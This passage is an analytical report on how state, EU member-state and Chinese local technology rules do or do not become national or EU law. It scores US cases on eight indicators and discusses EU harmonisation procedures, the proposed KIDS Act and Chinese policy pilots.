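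### Eleven successes and two failures

The Institute compared eleven state policies that the federal government had taken up with two that it had not, using seven factors: lessons from state experience, cost data, spillover effects on surrounding states, adoption by other states, federal assistance, business support, and a push by state champions. Champions seemed to matter most, closely followed by spillovers. The Institute concluded that these two together appeared to be enough for federal uptake even when few states had the policy. Business support helped but was not always critical, and cost data did not seem to matter.

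Eleven successes are good evidence of which factors a policy doesn't need. If several became federal law when nobody had cost figures, cost figures aren't necessary. But whether champions and spillovers are enough depends on how many failed policies also had them, and two failures are too few to settle that. Even if three-quarters of all failed policies had both, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that neither of two failures picked at random did, so finding two failures without the combination wouldn't rule out that possibility.

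The Institute also named two state programmes as likely to affect federal policy, and the results were mixed. In 2010 federal agencies used their existing powers to issue greenhouse-gas limits for cars in line with California's. But Congress has never enacted a national version of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the northeastern states' cap on power-plant emissions. Trachtman's *Building Climate Policy in the States* (2019) still described political and institutional constraints on what Washington could enact, more than a decade after those states began work on the initiative.

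### Scoring the sixteen cases

The scores below are this report's own, and another coder would disagree with some of them. For a rule that became federal law, an indicator counts if an observer could have seen it in the twelve months before enactment. For the others, it counts if an observer could have seen it in the year a federal bill came closest to becoming law: 2009 for breach notices, 2013 for sales tax, 2017 for driverless cars, 2019 for net neutrality, 2020 for biometrics, 2022 for privacy, 2023 for repair and 2026 for children's design rules.

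1. Breadth: at least 20 states have the rule.
2. Bipartisan adoption: at least one Republican-run and one Democratic-run state have it.
3. Conflicting duties: at least two states impose different duties on a product that companies sell nationwide.
4. Industry demand: most of the regulated industry asks for a federal law or endorses one.
5. State champion: officials or advocates from an adopting state campaign in Washington for a federal rule.
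6. Narrow harm: the rule targets one specific harm that no organised group defends.
7. Federal carrier: a federal law or agency already covers the subject, or leaders have put the text into a larger bill.
8. State deadline: a demanding state law is due to take effect within about a year.

A question mark means that the score is doubtful.

| Rule | 1 Breadth | 2 Both parties | 3 Conflict | 4 Industry | 5 Champion | 6 Narrow harm | 7 Carrier | 8 Deadline |
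|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enacted** | | | | | | | | |
| Car exhaust | No | No | No | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes | No |
| Do-not-call lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No? | No | Yes | No |
| Spam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Genetic discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes? | No? | Yes? | No |
| Microbeads | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Food labels | No | No | Yes? | Yes? | No? | No | Yes | Yes |
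| Free credit freezes | No? | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Yes? | Yes | No? |
| Intimate images | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No |
| **Not enacted** | | | | | | | | |
| Breach notices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No |
| Consumer privacy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No? | Yes |
| Biometric privacy | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Driverless cars | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
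| Net neutrality | No | No | Yes? | No | Yes? | No | Yes | No |
| Right to repair | No | No | Yes? | No | No? | No | No | Yes? |
| Online sales tax | No | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Children's design rules | No | Yes? | Yes | No? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

About a fifth of the 128 scores are doubtful. Some depend on how states are counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* lists 22 states with driverless-car laws in May 2018, but North Dakota and Utah had only ordered studies, which leaves exactly 20. Others depend on how motives are interpreted. The Service's *Genetic Discrimination* names the US Chamber of Commerce as the main opponent of the genetic discrimination bill, and a coder has to decide whether opposing a ban amounts to defending discrimination. The scoring of children's design rules depends on the year used, since no Republican-run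 state had such a law in 2024, when the Senate passed its bill.

### From counts to probabilities

A hypothetical indicator might be present in 6 of the 8 enacted rules and 2 of the 8 others. Because it is three times as common among the enacted rules, finding it in a new rule would triple the odds of enactment. With the illustrative base rate of 3%, the odds would rise from 0.031 (3 to 97) to 0.093. That is a probability of about 8.5%, so the rule would still be very likely to fail.

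The pattern would not be firm evidence either. If the indicator had no connection with enactment, a gap at least as large as 6 against 2 would still occur about one time in eight (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.13). Twice as many cases in the same proportions would give p = 0.01.

None of the real indicators did as well as 6 against 2.

| Indicator | Enacted, of 8 | Not enacted, of 8 | If every doubtful score helped it | If every doubtful score hurt it | A 3% chance becomes |
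|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow harm | 3 | 1 | 4 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 8.5% |
| Breadth | 4 | 2 | 5 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 5.8% |
| Federal carrier | 7 | 4 | 7 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 5.1% |
| Industry demand | 5 | 3 | 6 and 3 | 3 and 5 | 4.9% |
| Bipartisan adoption | 6 | 6 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 6 | 3.0% |
| State champion | 4 | 4 | 6 and 3 | 2 and 5 | 3.0% |
| State deadline | 2 | 3 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 2.0% |
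| Conflicting duties | 5 | 8 | 5 and 6 | 4 and 8 | 1.9% |

Narrow harm ranks first among the indicators, but that ranking rests on four rules, and reclassifying one of them would change the result a lot. Nearly every rule that succeeded had a federal carrier, but so did half of those that failed, so the absence of a carrier is more informative than its presence. Spam is the only rule here that became federal law without one.

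Bipartisan adoption did not separate the groups, probably because both contain many rules that got far enough to attract serious federal bills. The World Resources Institute ranks champions as the top factor. The result here contradicts that, at 2 against 5, but the doubtful scores could change it to 6 against 3, so these cases neither confirm nor refute the Institute's ranking.

Adding up the indicators doesn't help separate the two groups. The enacted rules average 4.5 out of eight and the others 3.9, and three rules in each group score five or more. Breach notices have the highest score, seven, but Congress has failed to pass a rule on them since 2005. Multiplying the effects of the top four indicators gives the same 35% chance for breach notices and for intimate images, which did become law. Multiplication also assumes that the indicators are independent, and they aren't, because an industry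 endorsement is much easier to get when the harm is narrow and nobody defends it.

### Does breadth alone predict anything?

How well breadth separates the two groups depends on the threshold. Four enacted rules and only one unenacted rule reached 30 states. Five or six enacted rules and seven unenacted ones reached five states, so at that threshold breadth is a slightly bad sign for enactment.

Among the rules that became national law, those on do-not-call lists, spam, genetic discrimination and intimate images had spread to 30 or more states, while those on car exhaust, microbeads and food labels had reached ten at most. Most of the rules that did not become national law had spread to a number of states in between. A rise from five states to twenty would therefore have been very little help, on its own, in predicting a national law.

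Even the result at 30 states is fragile, because the sixteen cases leave out widely adopted policies that Congress ignored, such as election-deepfake laws (31 states) and legal marijuana (38). With those two included, four of the seven rules adopted by more than 30 states became federal law, instead of four of five.

### Does industry demand help, or bring deadlock?

Congress enacted five of the eight rules for which industry wanted a federal law, and three of the eight for which industry did not. The difference is small, and the doubtful scores could reverse it.

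Industry demand was better at predicting what kind of law would pass. Four of the five laws that industry wanted were ceilings, though the one on car exhaust exempted California. Of the three laws it didn't ask for, only the one on credit freezes was a ceiling.

Industry requests for a federal law were less closely linked to conflicting state rules than the theory of defensive preemption suggests. Industry asked for a federal law in only six of the 13 cases where rules imposed conflicting duties. Pew Charitable Trusts quoted a Direct Marketing Association lobbyist complaining in 2001 of a "myriad of state lists" in different formats, which made mistaken calls more likely. Yet the association opposed do-not-call laws altogether. It had its own voluntary list, which three states had adopted as their rule.

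Spam fits the theory better, although the number of state laws was not what prompted the marketers to act. Ford (2005), in *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*, counts 36 state laws and says the uncertainty and conflict they created were part of the reason Congress acted. But Archie describes marketers following one fairly uniform set of practices that satisfied nearly all the state laws, until California's opt-in law made that unworkable.

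Congress deadlocked when companies wanted it to override state powers that had strong defenders in Washington. The clearest cases are breach notices and consumer privacy. On driverless cars, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017), from the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that the conference and several other associations of state officials, including the governors', sent the House two letters. The bill would have stopped states from regulating the operator of an automated car, which they have traditionally done. In March 2018, five senators asked for changes to the preemption clause and others.

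In May 2026 the House transport committee approved a federal framework for driverless trucks by 62 votes to 2 (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). Federal law already preempts state rules on truck safety, so the framework only had to extend that to automated trucks. It also requires a human aboard when a truck carries hazardous materials, and it is part of a $580 billion highway bill. The bill on driverless cars, which would extend federal preemption into new areas, had no such consensus. An industry group that includes Waymo pushed for it against union resistance, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

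So industry demand probably helps where a federal rule takes little away from the states, and helps much less where it takes a lot. But this interpretation is based on these same cases, so testing it would require other cases.

### Do deadlines predict timing better than substance?

Two enacted rules and three unenacted ones had a state deadline, so a deadline does not help predict whether Congress will act. California's stronger privacy rules and Virginia's first ones were both due to take effect on 1 January 2023. Congress had not passed a federal privacy law by then, although a House committee had approved a bill almost unanimously five months earlier.

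Where a federal bill was already close, though, the deadline came near to fixing the date, as it did for spam and food labels.

Both federal laws also weakened the state rule that set the deadline. In the other six successes, Congress or the FTC kept the main duty largely intact. Two cases are very few, but the mechanism makes sense because the industry was in a hurry and was lobbying for a milder rule. As a state deadline approaches, a forecaster should expect any federal law to come sooner but think it less likely to be as strict as the state's.

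### Hindsight, selection and the date

The coder knew how every case ended, which may have influenced the coding. This matters most for the federal carrier, because nobody in 2015 would have listed a marine-research programme as a likely carrier for food-labelling rules, and histories of failed bills seldom record which carriers might have been available. I think the 7 against 4 result therefore overstates the difference between the groups.

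Some indicators also look more predictive than they were because of when they were scored. A year before the microbead law, only Illinois had a ban, so the rule had neither bipartisan adoption nor conflicting duties. A year before CAN-SPAM, California had not passed its opt-in law, so there was no deadline. A year before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, no senator had introduced the bill, so no company could have endorsed it. Counts made after a federal law passes can also mislead. The National Human Genome Research Institute (2020) lists 35 states with laws on genetic discrimination in employment, but that list dates from twelve years after the federal act.

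Other indicators were present for so long that they could not help predict when Congress would act. By 2008 the arguments over genetic discrimination had barely changed since the first federal bills in 1993 and 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service, but control of the House had changed. Events could also undo a bill's strong position. At the end of 2017 hardly any forecaster would have bet heavily against the driverless-car bill, but the following March an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

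The choice of cases has the opposite effect. All eight failures had a federal bill, while the typical failed state rule never gets one, so breadth and the federal carrier would probably look like better predictors if compared against ordinary failures. The last column of the table also applies ratios from these near misses to a base rate for all state rules. The 8.5% therefore illustrates how far one indicator can move a forecast, and is not an estimate of any particular bill's chances.

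The date of the decision separated the groups better than any of the eight indicators. Six of the eight enacted rules became law before 2017, while only two of the eight others had their best chance before then. This is the same 6 against 2 split as in the invented example (p = 0.13), and I chose the cut-off after seeing the dates. If the difference is real, it would lower a 3% chance to about 1% for a rule that reaches Congress today.

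Driverless cars show the change within a single issue. In 2017 the House commerce committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act 54 to 0, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *SELF DRIVE Act to Face House Floor Vote* (2017). In February 2026 a new version advanced 12 to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, but still predicted an eventual bipartisan law.

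Glicksman and Levy noticed that environmentalists turned to the states when Washington was unreceptive, and Governing's *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms* describes reform groups in general doing the same. Polarisation may also have strengthened this pattern. If so, adoption by twenty states in 2026 would be weaker evidence that a national law will follow than adoption by twenty in 2003. On some subjects, the states that have not adopted a rule actively oppose it. *Climate Governance and Federalism in the United States* describes states that resist federal climate policies and jointly sue over them.

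Some of the apparent decline may have arisen because recent rules have had less time to become national law. If Congress enacted the driverless-car and children's bills, the share of cases dating from before 2017 would fall from 75% to 60% among successes and rise from 25% to 33% among failures.

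## Member-state technology rules and EU law

State rules conflicted in all eight American cases where Congress did not act, so conflict alone doesn't make Congress act. In the EU, conflict between member states' rules is also a legal ground for acting. Member states must send the EU many of their draft rules, so a forecaster can see a national rule months before it passes.

### What Article 114 allows

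*The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly?* notes that the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act all rest on Article 114, the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise national laws. Differences between national laws, however, don't always justify using it. In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. Hofmann explains that a measure must actively contribute to the single market. But the Court also accepted that the EU may act against obstacles that don't exist yet, provided they are likely to appear. A few national drafts can therefore support an EU law before any state has passed its own.

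The choice of treaty article also determines how many states have to agree. Measures under Article 114 need a qualified majority in the Council, whereas the main alternative, Article 352, needs unanimity. Chilling Competition's *The key to understand the Digital Markets Act* (2020) suggests that the Commission avoided Article 352 because of the unanimity requirement, or because it would have denied Parliament an equal say.

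The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* excludes taxes, the free movement of persons and the rights of employees from Article 114. Because of the tax exclusion, an EU digital services tax, which would fall on the revenue of large online companies, needs unanimous approval from member states. The Commission proposed one in 2018, but Ireland, Denmark and Sweden opposed it. France, Italy, Austria and Spain then passed their own, and none of these taxes has become EU law.

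Member states have little room for stricter rules on a subject once the EU has harmonised it. A state can ask the Commission for permission to keep an existing stricter rule, but only on limited grounds. To introduce a new one, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state. A technology law under Article 114 usually limits how strict national rules can be, unless its text leaves states some freedom.

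### Early warning and the power to delay

Since 1984 member states have had to notify the Commission of draft technical rules for products, and a European Commission report dates the extension to online services to 1998. The drafts appear in a public database, the Technical Regulation Information System (TRIS). The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* describes what follows:

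1. The state may not adopt the draft for three months, while the Commission and the other states examine it.
2. If any of them thinks the draft would obstruct trade or conflict with EU law, it can issue a "detailed opinion". This adds three months for products and one month for online services, and the state has to explain how it will respond.
3. If the EU is planning or already negotiating a law on the same subject, the Commission can block the draft for 12 to 18 months.

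National courts can refuse to apply a rule that the state failed to notify or adopted too early.

TRIS partly solves the denominator problem. States must report when they abandon a draft, so the database records failures as well as successes. A researcher could use it to calculate what share of notified rules the EU later took up, though nobody seems to have done so. The database also shows who objects. Companies and other outsiders sent 1,618 comments between 2016 and 2020, including 597 in 2020, according to the European Commission's *Operation of the single market transparency directive from 2016 to 2020* (2022).

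A block under the third step strongly suggests that EU legislation is coming, because the Commission can use it only when such legislation is planned or under way. The block also stops the rule from spreading between states, so a count of national laws is not very informative after that date.

### Which states upload their rules, and who wins

The political scientist Tanja Börzel calls a state's effort to turn its own rule into EU law "uploading". A state that succeeds has little to change at home, while other states have to "download" an unfamiliar rule. Börzel used EU environmental policy to distinguish three strategies. Pace-setters push their own strict rules, foot-draggers try to delay or weaken EU rules that would cost them a lot, and fence-sitters do neither. A state's choice depends on its goals and on whether it has the staff, money and expertise to influence a proposal.

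This research is much more useful for predicting which member states will try to shape EU law than which will succeed. A pace-setter still has to persuade the Commission to write a proposal and then a qualified majority to accept it.

Research on the Council deals with the later stage. In 2006 Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues published a study of 66 Commission proposals. Experts had placed each state's position on each disputed point on a scale from 0 to 100, and had rated how much the state cared about it. One of the most accurate models simply averaged the positions:

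predicted outcome = Σ (power × importance × position) / Σ (power × importance)

Models that tracked the formal voting rules in detail did worse, apparently because governments look for a compromise even when they could outvote a minority. Even the best predictions missed by more than 20 points on average. Jonathan Golub later found that Germany, France and Italy got less of what they wanted than several smaller states did.

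The averaging model suggests that a strict national rule will lose some of its strictness as it becomes EU law. The model doesn't cover proposals the Commission never made, because the 66 proposals studied were all ones the Commission had made.

### Three German rules that reached Brussels

| Rule | First adopter | EU law | Years between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Hesse, 1970 | Directive, 1995 | 25 | Scaled up and extended to companies |
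| Deadlines for removing illegal posts | Germany, 2017 | Digital Services Act, 2022 | 5 | Procedure kept, deadlines dropped |
| Special duties for the largest platforms | Germany, January 2021 | Digital Markets Act, 2022 | Under 2 | Scaled up; the German rule survives |

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, which covered public authorities and created an independent commissioner. West Germany followed with a federal law in 1977, which also covered companies. By 1990, when the Commission proposed a directive, seven of the twelve member states had data protection laws, and the lack of laws in the other five was interfering with business. In 1989, for example, the French data authority refused to let Fiat's French subsidiary send staff records to Italy, which had no such law, until Fiat signed a contract to protect the records. The political scientist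 Abraham Newman credits national data authorities with pushing the Commission to act, partly by threatening to stop such transfers.

The wait lasted 25 years partly because, until 1987, laws to harmonise the market needed unanimity, so any government without a data protection law could have vetoed a European one.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly illegal posts, and usually seven days for other illegal posts. Fines could reach €50 million. Germany notified the draft through TRIS and passed it after the waiting period. France and Austria then wrote similar laws, although the French Constitutional Council struck down most of the French one in June 2020. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act that December, citing fragmented national rules as a reason.

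The EU act kept the German law's complaint procedure and public reports, but it set no fixed deadlines for ordinary complaints and let users appeal when a platform removes their posts. The deadlines were the German law's main duty, so the rule doesn't count as scaled up. Like California with its opt-in rule for email, Germany helped bring about the law that displaced its own, most of which it repealed in 2024.

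The third German rule, section 19a of the competition act, lets the Federal Cartel Office identify the most powerful digital companies and forbid practices such as favouring their own services in rankings. It took effect in January 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act, so the Commission had no German results to learn from when it wrote its proposal. Both texts drew on the same competition cases against large platforms, and their similarity may reflect parallel responses more than copying.

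Germany, France and the Netherlands campaigned to keep room for national action. The final Digital Markets Act bars member states from imposing on the platforms it regulates extra duties meant to keep digital markets fair, but it leaves national competition rules such as Germany's section 19a in force. *The Digital Markets Act's Legal Basis* argues that the choice of Article 114 affects how courts should interpret the relationship between the act and national rules. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé (2026), in *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality*, doubt that the act is a valid harmonisation measure, given how the Commission enforces it.

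### When a state can't regulate the platform at all

Austria's version of the German law, in force from 2021, led to the *Google Ireland* ruling. Google, Meta and TikTok, which have their EU headquarters in Ireland, argued that Austria could not impose its duties on them, and in November 2023 the Court of Justice agreed. Under the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, a state may act against a particular online service based in another member state if it has specific grounds, but it may not impose general duties on a category of such services.

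Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the ruling blocks much of what the other 26 member states might want to require of them. Shipan and Volden suggested that local rules are more likely to build momentum where local powers are limited, and the ruling limits member states' powers in this way. Advocates who win a law in Austria still have to seek one at the EU level, because the Austrian law doesn't bind the companies they were targeting.

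A member state can still decide what content is illegal on its territory. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle complaints about anything illegal under EU or national law, so when a state bans a new kind of content, the EU complaint procedure already covers it. National rules that impose new duties on platforms therefore create more pressure for an EU law than rules that only make content illegal.

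### National minimum ages for social media

A minimum age for social media imposes a duty on platforms. France passed one in 2023, but it never took effect because the Commission objected that it conflicted with EU law. The Digital Services Act itself sets no minimum age (Future of Privacy Forum, *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*). In November 2025 the European Parliament asked for an EU-wide limit of 16, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Six months later The Next Web (2026) reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen preferred one EU rule to 27 national ones.

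France tried again to restrict minors' access to social media before the Commission had a proposal ready. A formal opinion from the Commission made French lawmakers revise their bill, and the two chambers agreed on the revised text on 21 July (Munch, 2026, *France bans under 15 from accessing social media*). In mid-August the Constitutional Council struck it down on free-speech grounds. Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports that the next draft allows children aged 13 to 15 to use social media with parental consent.

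The Commission published its own bill, the EU KIDS Act, two days after that draft. Under the bill, children under 13 could not have accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could use only a limited "mini account" run through a parent's account, with an hour of screen time a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Children could open their own accounts from age 15.

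On 29 October the Commission used its blocking power to postpone for 12 months any national draft that overlaps with the KIDS Act, starting with an Austrian social media ban for children under 14. A spokesman called this "absolutely necessary" to prevent a fragmented market, according to News.at's *Social-Media-Verbot vorerst auf Eis gelegt* (2026). Brussels also feared that governments with their own laws would be in no hurry to pass the EU one, according to The New Indian Express' *EU hits pause on country-level social media bans for children* (2026). Political scientists would call this the pressure valve effect, and the Commission acted to prevent it.

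| State | Position or rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ban under 14 | Blocked until July 2027 |
| France | 15, or 13 with parental consent | Second Commission decision due in mid-December |
| Greece | Own law, drafted before the EU proposal | Due to take effect in January |
| Germany | Wants a limit of 13 | Still working on its own law |
| Denmark | Wants 15 without exceptions | Wants its own limit until the EU law applies |
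| Spain and Sweden | Want states to be free to set a higher age | Negotiating in the Council |
| Estonia | Opposes age limits | Negotiating in the Council |

Most of these positions come from a meeting of ministers on 20 November, summarised in Ströbele Romero's *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (2026). Austria reacted to the delay by lobbying harder. Two members of its government wrote to the Commission that Brussels had to deliver "now", according to News.at's *Social-Media-Verbot* (2026).

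The Austrian block will probably expire before the EU's KIDS Act passes. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act each took almost two years from proposal to adoption, and the AI Act took more than three. At the faster pace, the KIDS Act would pass in the summer of 2028, after even an 18-month block had ended. The EU can move faster in an emergency, as when it adopted Covid travel certificates in three months in 2021, and the Commission hopes for a deal on the KIDS Act within months. But the Council has only begun negotiating. Meineck (2026), in *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen*, reports that the first compromise text, written by the Irish government as chair of the talks, adds a night-time lockout of at least eight hours for minors and leaves the age limit for later.

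### What states may still add on AI

The EU regulated AI before most member states did. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it cited the prospect of diverging national rules as a reason to act. No member state had a general AI law at the time, so an indicator that counts adopting states would have been at zero. The act mostly prevents stricter national rules. Its opening recital bars member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act allows it. It permits, for example, stricter national rules on police use of facial recognition and laws that give workers more protection. States can also still legislate on subjects that the act doesn't cover, including much of criminal law.

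Italy's AI law, in force since October 2025, mostly covers matters the AI Act leaves to member states. It makes harmful deepfakes a crime, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, and requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI services. The Commission asked for changes to the draft in November 2024 because parts of it covered matters the AI Act already governs.

The parental consent rule is the most likely to gain an EU counterpart, though the EU version would probably impose a different main duty. Under the KIDS Act, AI companions and chatbots would be off by default for minors, and companies could not design them to create emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026). Irish negotiators want chatbot providers to warn parents early when a child's conversations point to a serious risk such as suicidal thoughts.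 The Netherlands and Spain had asked for chatbots to be included, as Euronews' *The Netherlands, Spain push for EU-wide minimum age on social media* (2026) reports, so the AI rules are part of a proposed law about social media.

In June 2025, Denmark proposed giving people a right, within copyright law, to stop others from sharing realistic AI imitations of their face or voice. It planned for the right to take effect in March 2026 and hoped to interest other governments in the idea while it chaired the Council in late 2025. The AI Act requires only that people who publish deepfakes disclose them, so a right over one's likeness would be new in EU law. But Denmark needs an EU version less than Austria needs an EU minimum age, because the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to handle Danish complaints about imitations that are illegal in Denmark.

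By contrast, the EU has already legislated on sexual deepfakes. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires every member state to make sharing them without consent a crime by June 2027, and states can adopt stricter rules. The directive passed a year before the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States.

### Which indicators carry over

| Indicator | Use in the EU |
|---|---|
| 1. Breadth | Weak. One to three national laws can be enough, and the Commission can freeze the count |
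| 2. Bipartisan adoption | Replace with a count of governments and their populations |
| 3. Conflicting duties | Stronger than in the US, because conflict, or the prospect of it, is a legal ground |
| 4. Industry demand | Unclear. Platforms argue against strict age limits, and the Commission proposed them anyway |
| 5. State champion | Stronger, because the champion's ministers vote in the Council |
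| 6. Narrow harm | Carries over, with sexual deepfakes as the main example |
| 7. Federal carrier | Replace with a Commission proposal under an article that avoids unanimity |
| 8. State deadline | Weaker, because the Commission can postpone the national law |

These judgments are more hypotheses than results. They rest on a few cases, and scholars remember most of those because they were successes.

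A national rule's chance of becoming EU law can rise sharply when the Commission proposes an EU version. If the Commission has a 10% chance of making that proposal, and 80% of such proposals become law, the rule's chance is 8% before the proposal and 80% after it. In Congress, introducing a bill barely changes the odds. Commission proposals can still fail, as the AI Liability Directive did when the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

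Once an EU law has been proposed, another indicator is whether enough states support it to form a qualified majority (15 states with 65% of the population). An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Blocking a measure takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general AI models. Together they had about 47% of the population, but three states are too few to block a law, and the AI Act kept a lighter set of binding rules.

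The positions states took at the November meeting allow the same count for the KIDS Act. Estonia opposed an age limit, and seven other states took no clear position on one. Those eight have only about 8% of the population, so if the other 19 all support some limit, they easily clear both thresholds. The exact age is harder to agree on. Germany, Spain and Sweden, none of which is asking for a uniform 15, have about 32% of the population, or 36% with Portugal and Hungary, which are both undecided. But Germany wants a lower limit, while Spain and Sweden want room for higher ones, so they are more likely to bargain over the text than to block it together. An EU minimum age is therefore much more likely than an EU minimum age of 15 that no state may raise.

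## Chinese local pilots and national rules

Chinese cities have no vote on national rules, whereas Spain and Germany can bargain over an EU minimum age because their ministers vote on it. The central government decides whether to extend a city's rule to the whole country, and often it also chose the city that would test the rule. So if ten cities have the same rule, they may have decided separately or followed one instruction from Beijing, and a forecaster has to find out which.

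### How a pilot becomes national policy

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann (2008), in *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, describes a process that "legitimizes local initiative while maintaining ultimate hierarchical control". The economists Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, set out the usual steps:

1. A central ministry publishes guidelines for a trial. Other ministries or the State Council sign them too if the subject crosses ministry boundaries.
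2. The ministry assigns the sites or asks for volunteers. It usually names provinces, which then choose cities or counties.
3. Each site publishes its own plan, and the ministry may add sites in later waves.
4. If the ministry judges the trial a success, it promotes some sites as "demonstration zones" for other officials to study, and the centre issues a document that makes the policy national.
5. If the trial disappoints, it stops expanding. The centre seldom cancels one openly.

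The last step makes forecasts hard to score, because a failed pilot can look like a slow one for years. Successful trials can also take a long time. Heilmann recounts that China experimented with state-owned companies from 1978 to the mid-1990s without changing their privileged status. Those trials weakened opposition, but the Asian financial crisis and China's entry into the World Trade Organization finally triggered the larger reforms.

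A city's people's congress can also pass its own regulations, without any ministry promising to act on them. Most cities may legislate only on a short list of subjects, such as urban management and environmental protection. Shenzhen has more freedom because national lawmakers have let it depart from national law within its special economic zone since 1992. They gave Shanghai a similar power for its Pudong district in 2021.

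Under Xi Jinping, the line between local initiative and central direction has blurred. Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, studied a campaign to promote start-ups. The centre first issued a general policy, then gave Fujian and Guangdong different directions for adapting it, and planned to revise the policy based on their results. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which follows two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment, argues that local officials are now obliged to experiment. If so, a new local rule is weaker evidence that anyone in the city wanted it.

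### What happened to 633 experiments

Wang and Yang searched nearly all published government documents from 1980 to 2020 for the Chinese terms for "experimentation points" and "experimental zones". They grouped the resulting 19,812 documents into 633 experiments, started by 98 central ministries and commissions. On average, an experiment had just over two waves and lasted 2.25 years. Their database includes documents that the government later revoked, so it covers failed experiments as well as successful ones. It leaves out local ideas that the central government never endorsed.

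The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, says that test sites should be fairly representative of the country. Wang and Yang checked this by comparing GDP per person in test sites and other places in the year before each experiment. The test sites were richer in 80.7% of the experiments, and the difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in 50.5%.

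Career incentives and patronage account for nearly half of this bias. Cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. When a new minister had once worked full-time in a province, the number of experiments the ministry assigned to that province immediately rose by 28.8%. Cities with recent unrest were less likely to be chosen.

Local leaders also put extra effort into pilots, and they had a career incentive to do so. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, while taking part in a failed one was not associated with a similar gain. During a trial, local governments spent about 5% more on the relevant budget category, and the increase was larger where the leader had more to gain. Spending did not rise in this way in places that received the policy only when it went national.

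The centre extended 53.9% of the experiments to the whole country. Whether it had published a timetable for doing so before the trial began made a large difference:

| Before the trial, the centre had | Share of experiments | Extended nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Set a national timetable | 30.7% | 62.0% |
| Set no timetable | 69.3% | 36.2% |

The two groups average 44%, not 53.9%, probably because they include about 100 experiments that were still running. Forecasting 44% for every experiment in the table gives a Brier score of 0.247, and forecasting each group's own rate gives 0.232. That is only a 6% improvement, and the group rates come from the same experiments being forecast. But because the base rate is near 50%, forecasts have far more room to improve on it than in Congress, where predicting that every bill will fail already scores well.

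Pilot results misled the central government. Wang and Yang looked for events that would improve a trial's results without making the policy any better. If a test county's revenue from land sales doubled for reasons unrelated to the trial, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. If the local leader changed during a trial and the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger, the likelihood rose by 7.1 percentage points.

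Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth fell by 74% when it spread beyond the test sites, so a policy that added 1 percentage point to growth in its pilots would add about 0.26 points elsewhere. Places that resembled the test sites gained more than others. A trial in 1,246 counties gave them more control over their budgets. Richer counties gained and poorer ones lost, the projected net effect for the country was zero, and the central government did not extend the policy.

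These figures come from the 2021 version of the study. Wang and Yang (2025) report the same three main findings in the *Journal of Political Economy*. A forecaster can use the centre's errors if they are predictable. A weak policy tried in rich cities under ambitious leaders may be more likely to become national policy than a good one tried in poor cities.

### Officials' careers and the spread of local ideas

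Wang and Yang's 53.9% applies only after a ministry has taken up an idea. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) start before that point. They extracted the names of 115,679 policies from city governments' annual reports for 2004 to 2020 and traced each through 3.7 million documents. Local governments originated 94,685 of the policies, and the central government later took up 25.7% of those, as national policy or as a central pilot.

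If all of them had first become pilots, and 53.9% of the pilots had gone national, the share reaching the whole country would be about 14%. The true figure probably lies between 14% and 26%. This range isn't comparable with the much lower 3% used earlier to illustrate Congress, because Luo and colleagues count policy documents and exclude laws. A policy can be a slogan-like programme that imposes no duty on anyone, so the share of local rules that become binding national rules is surely lower.

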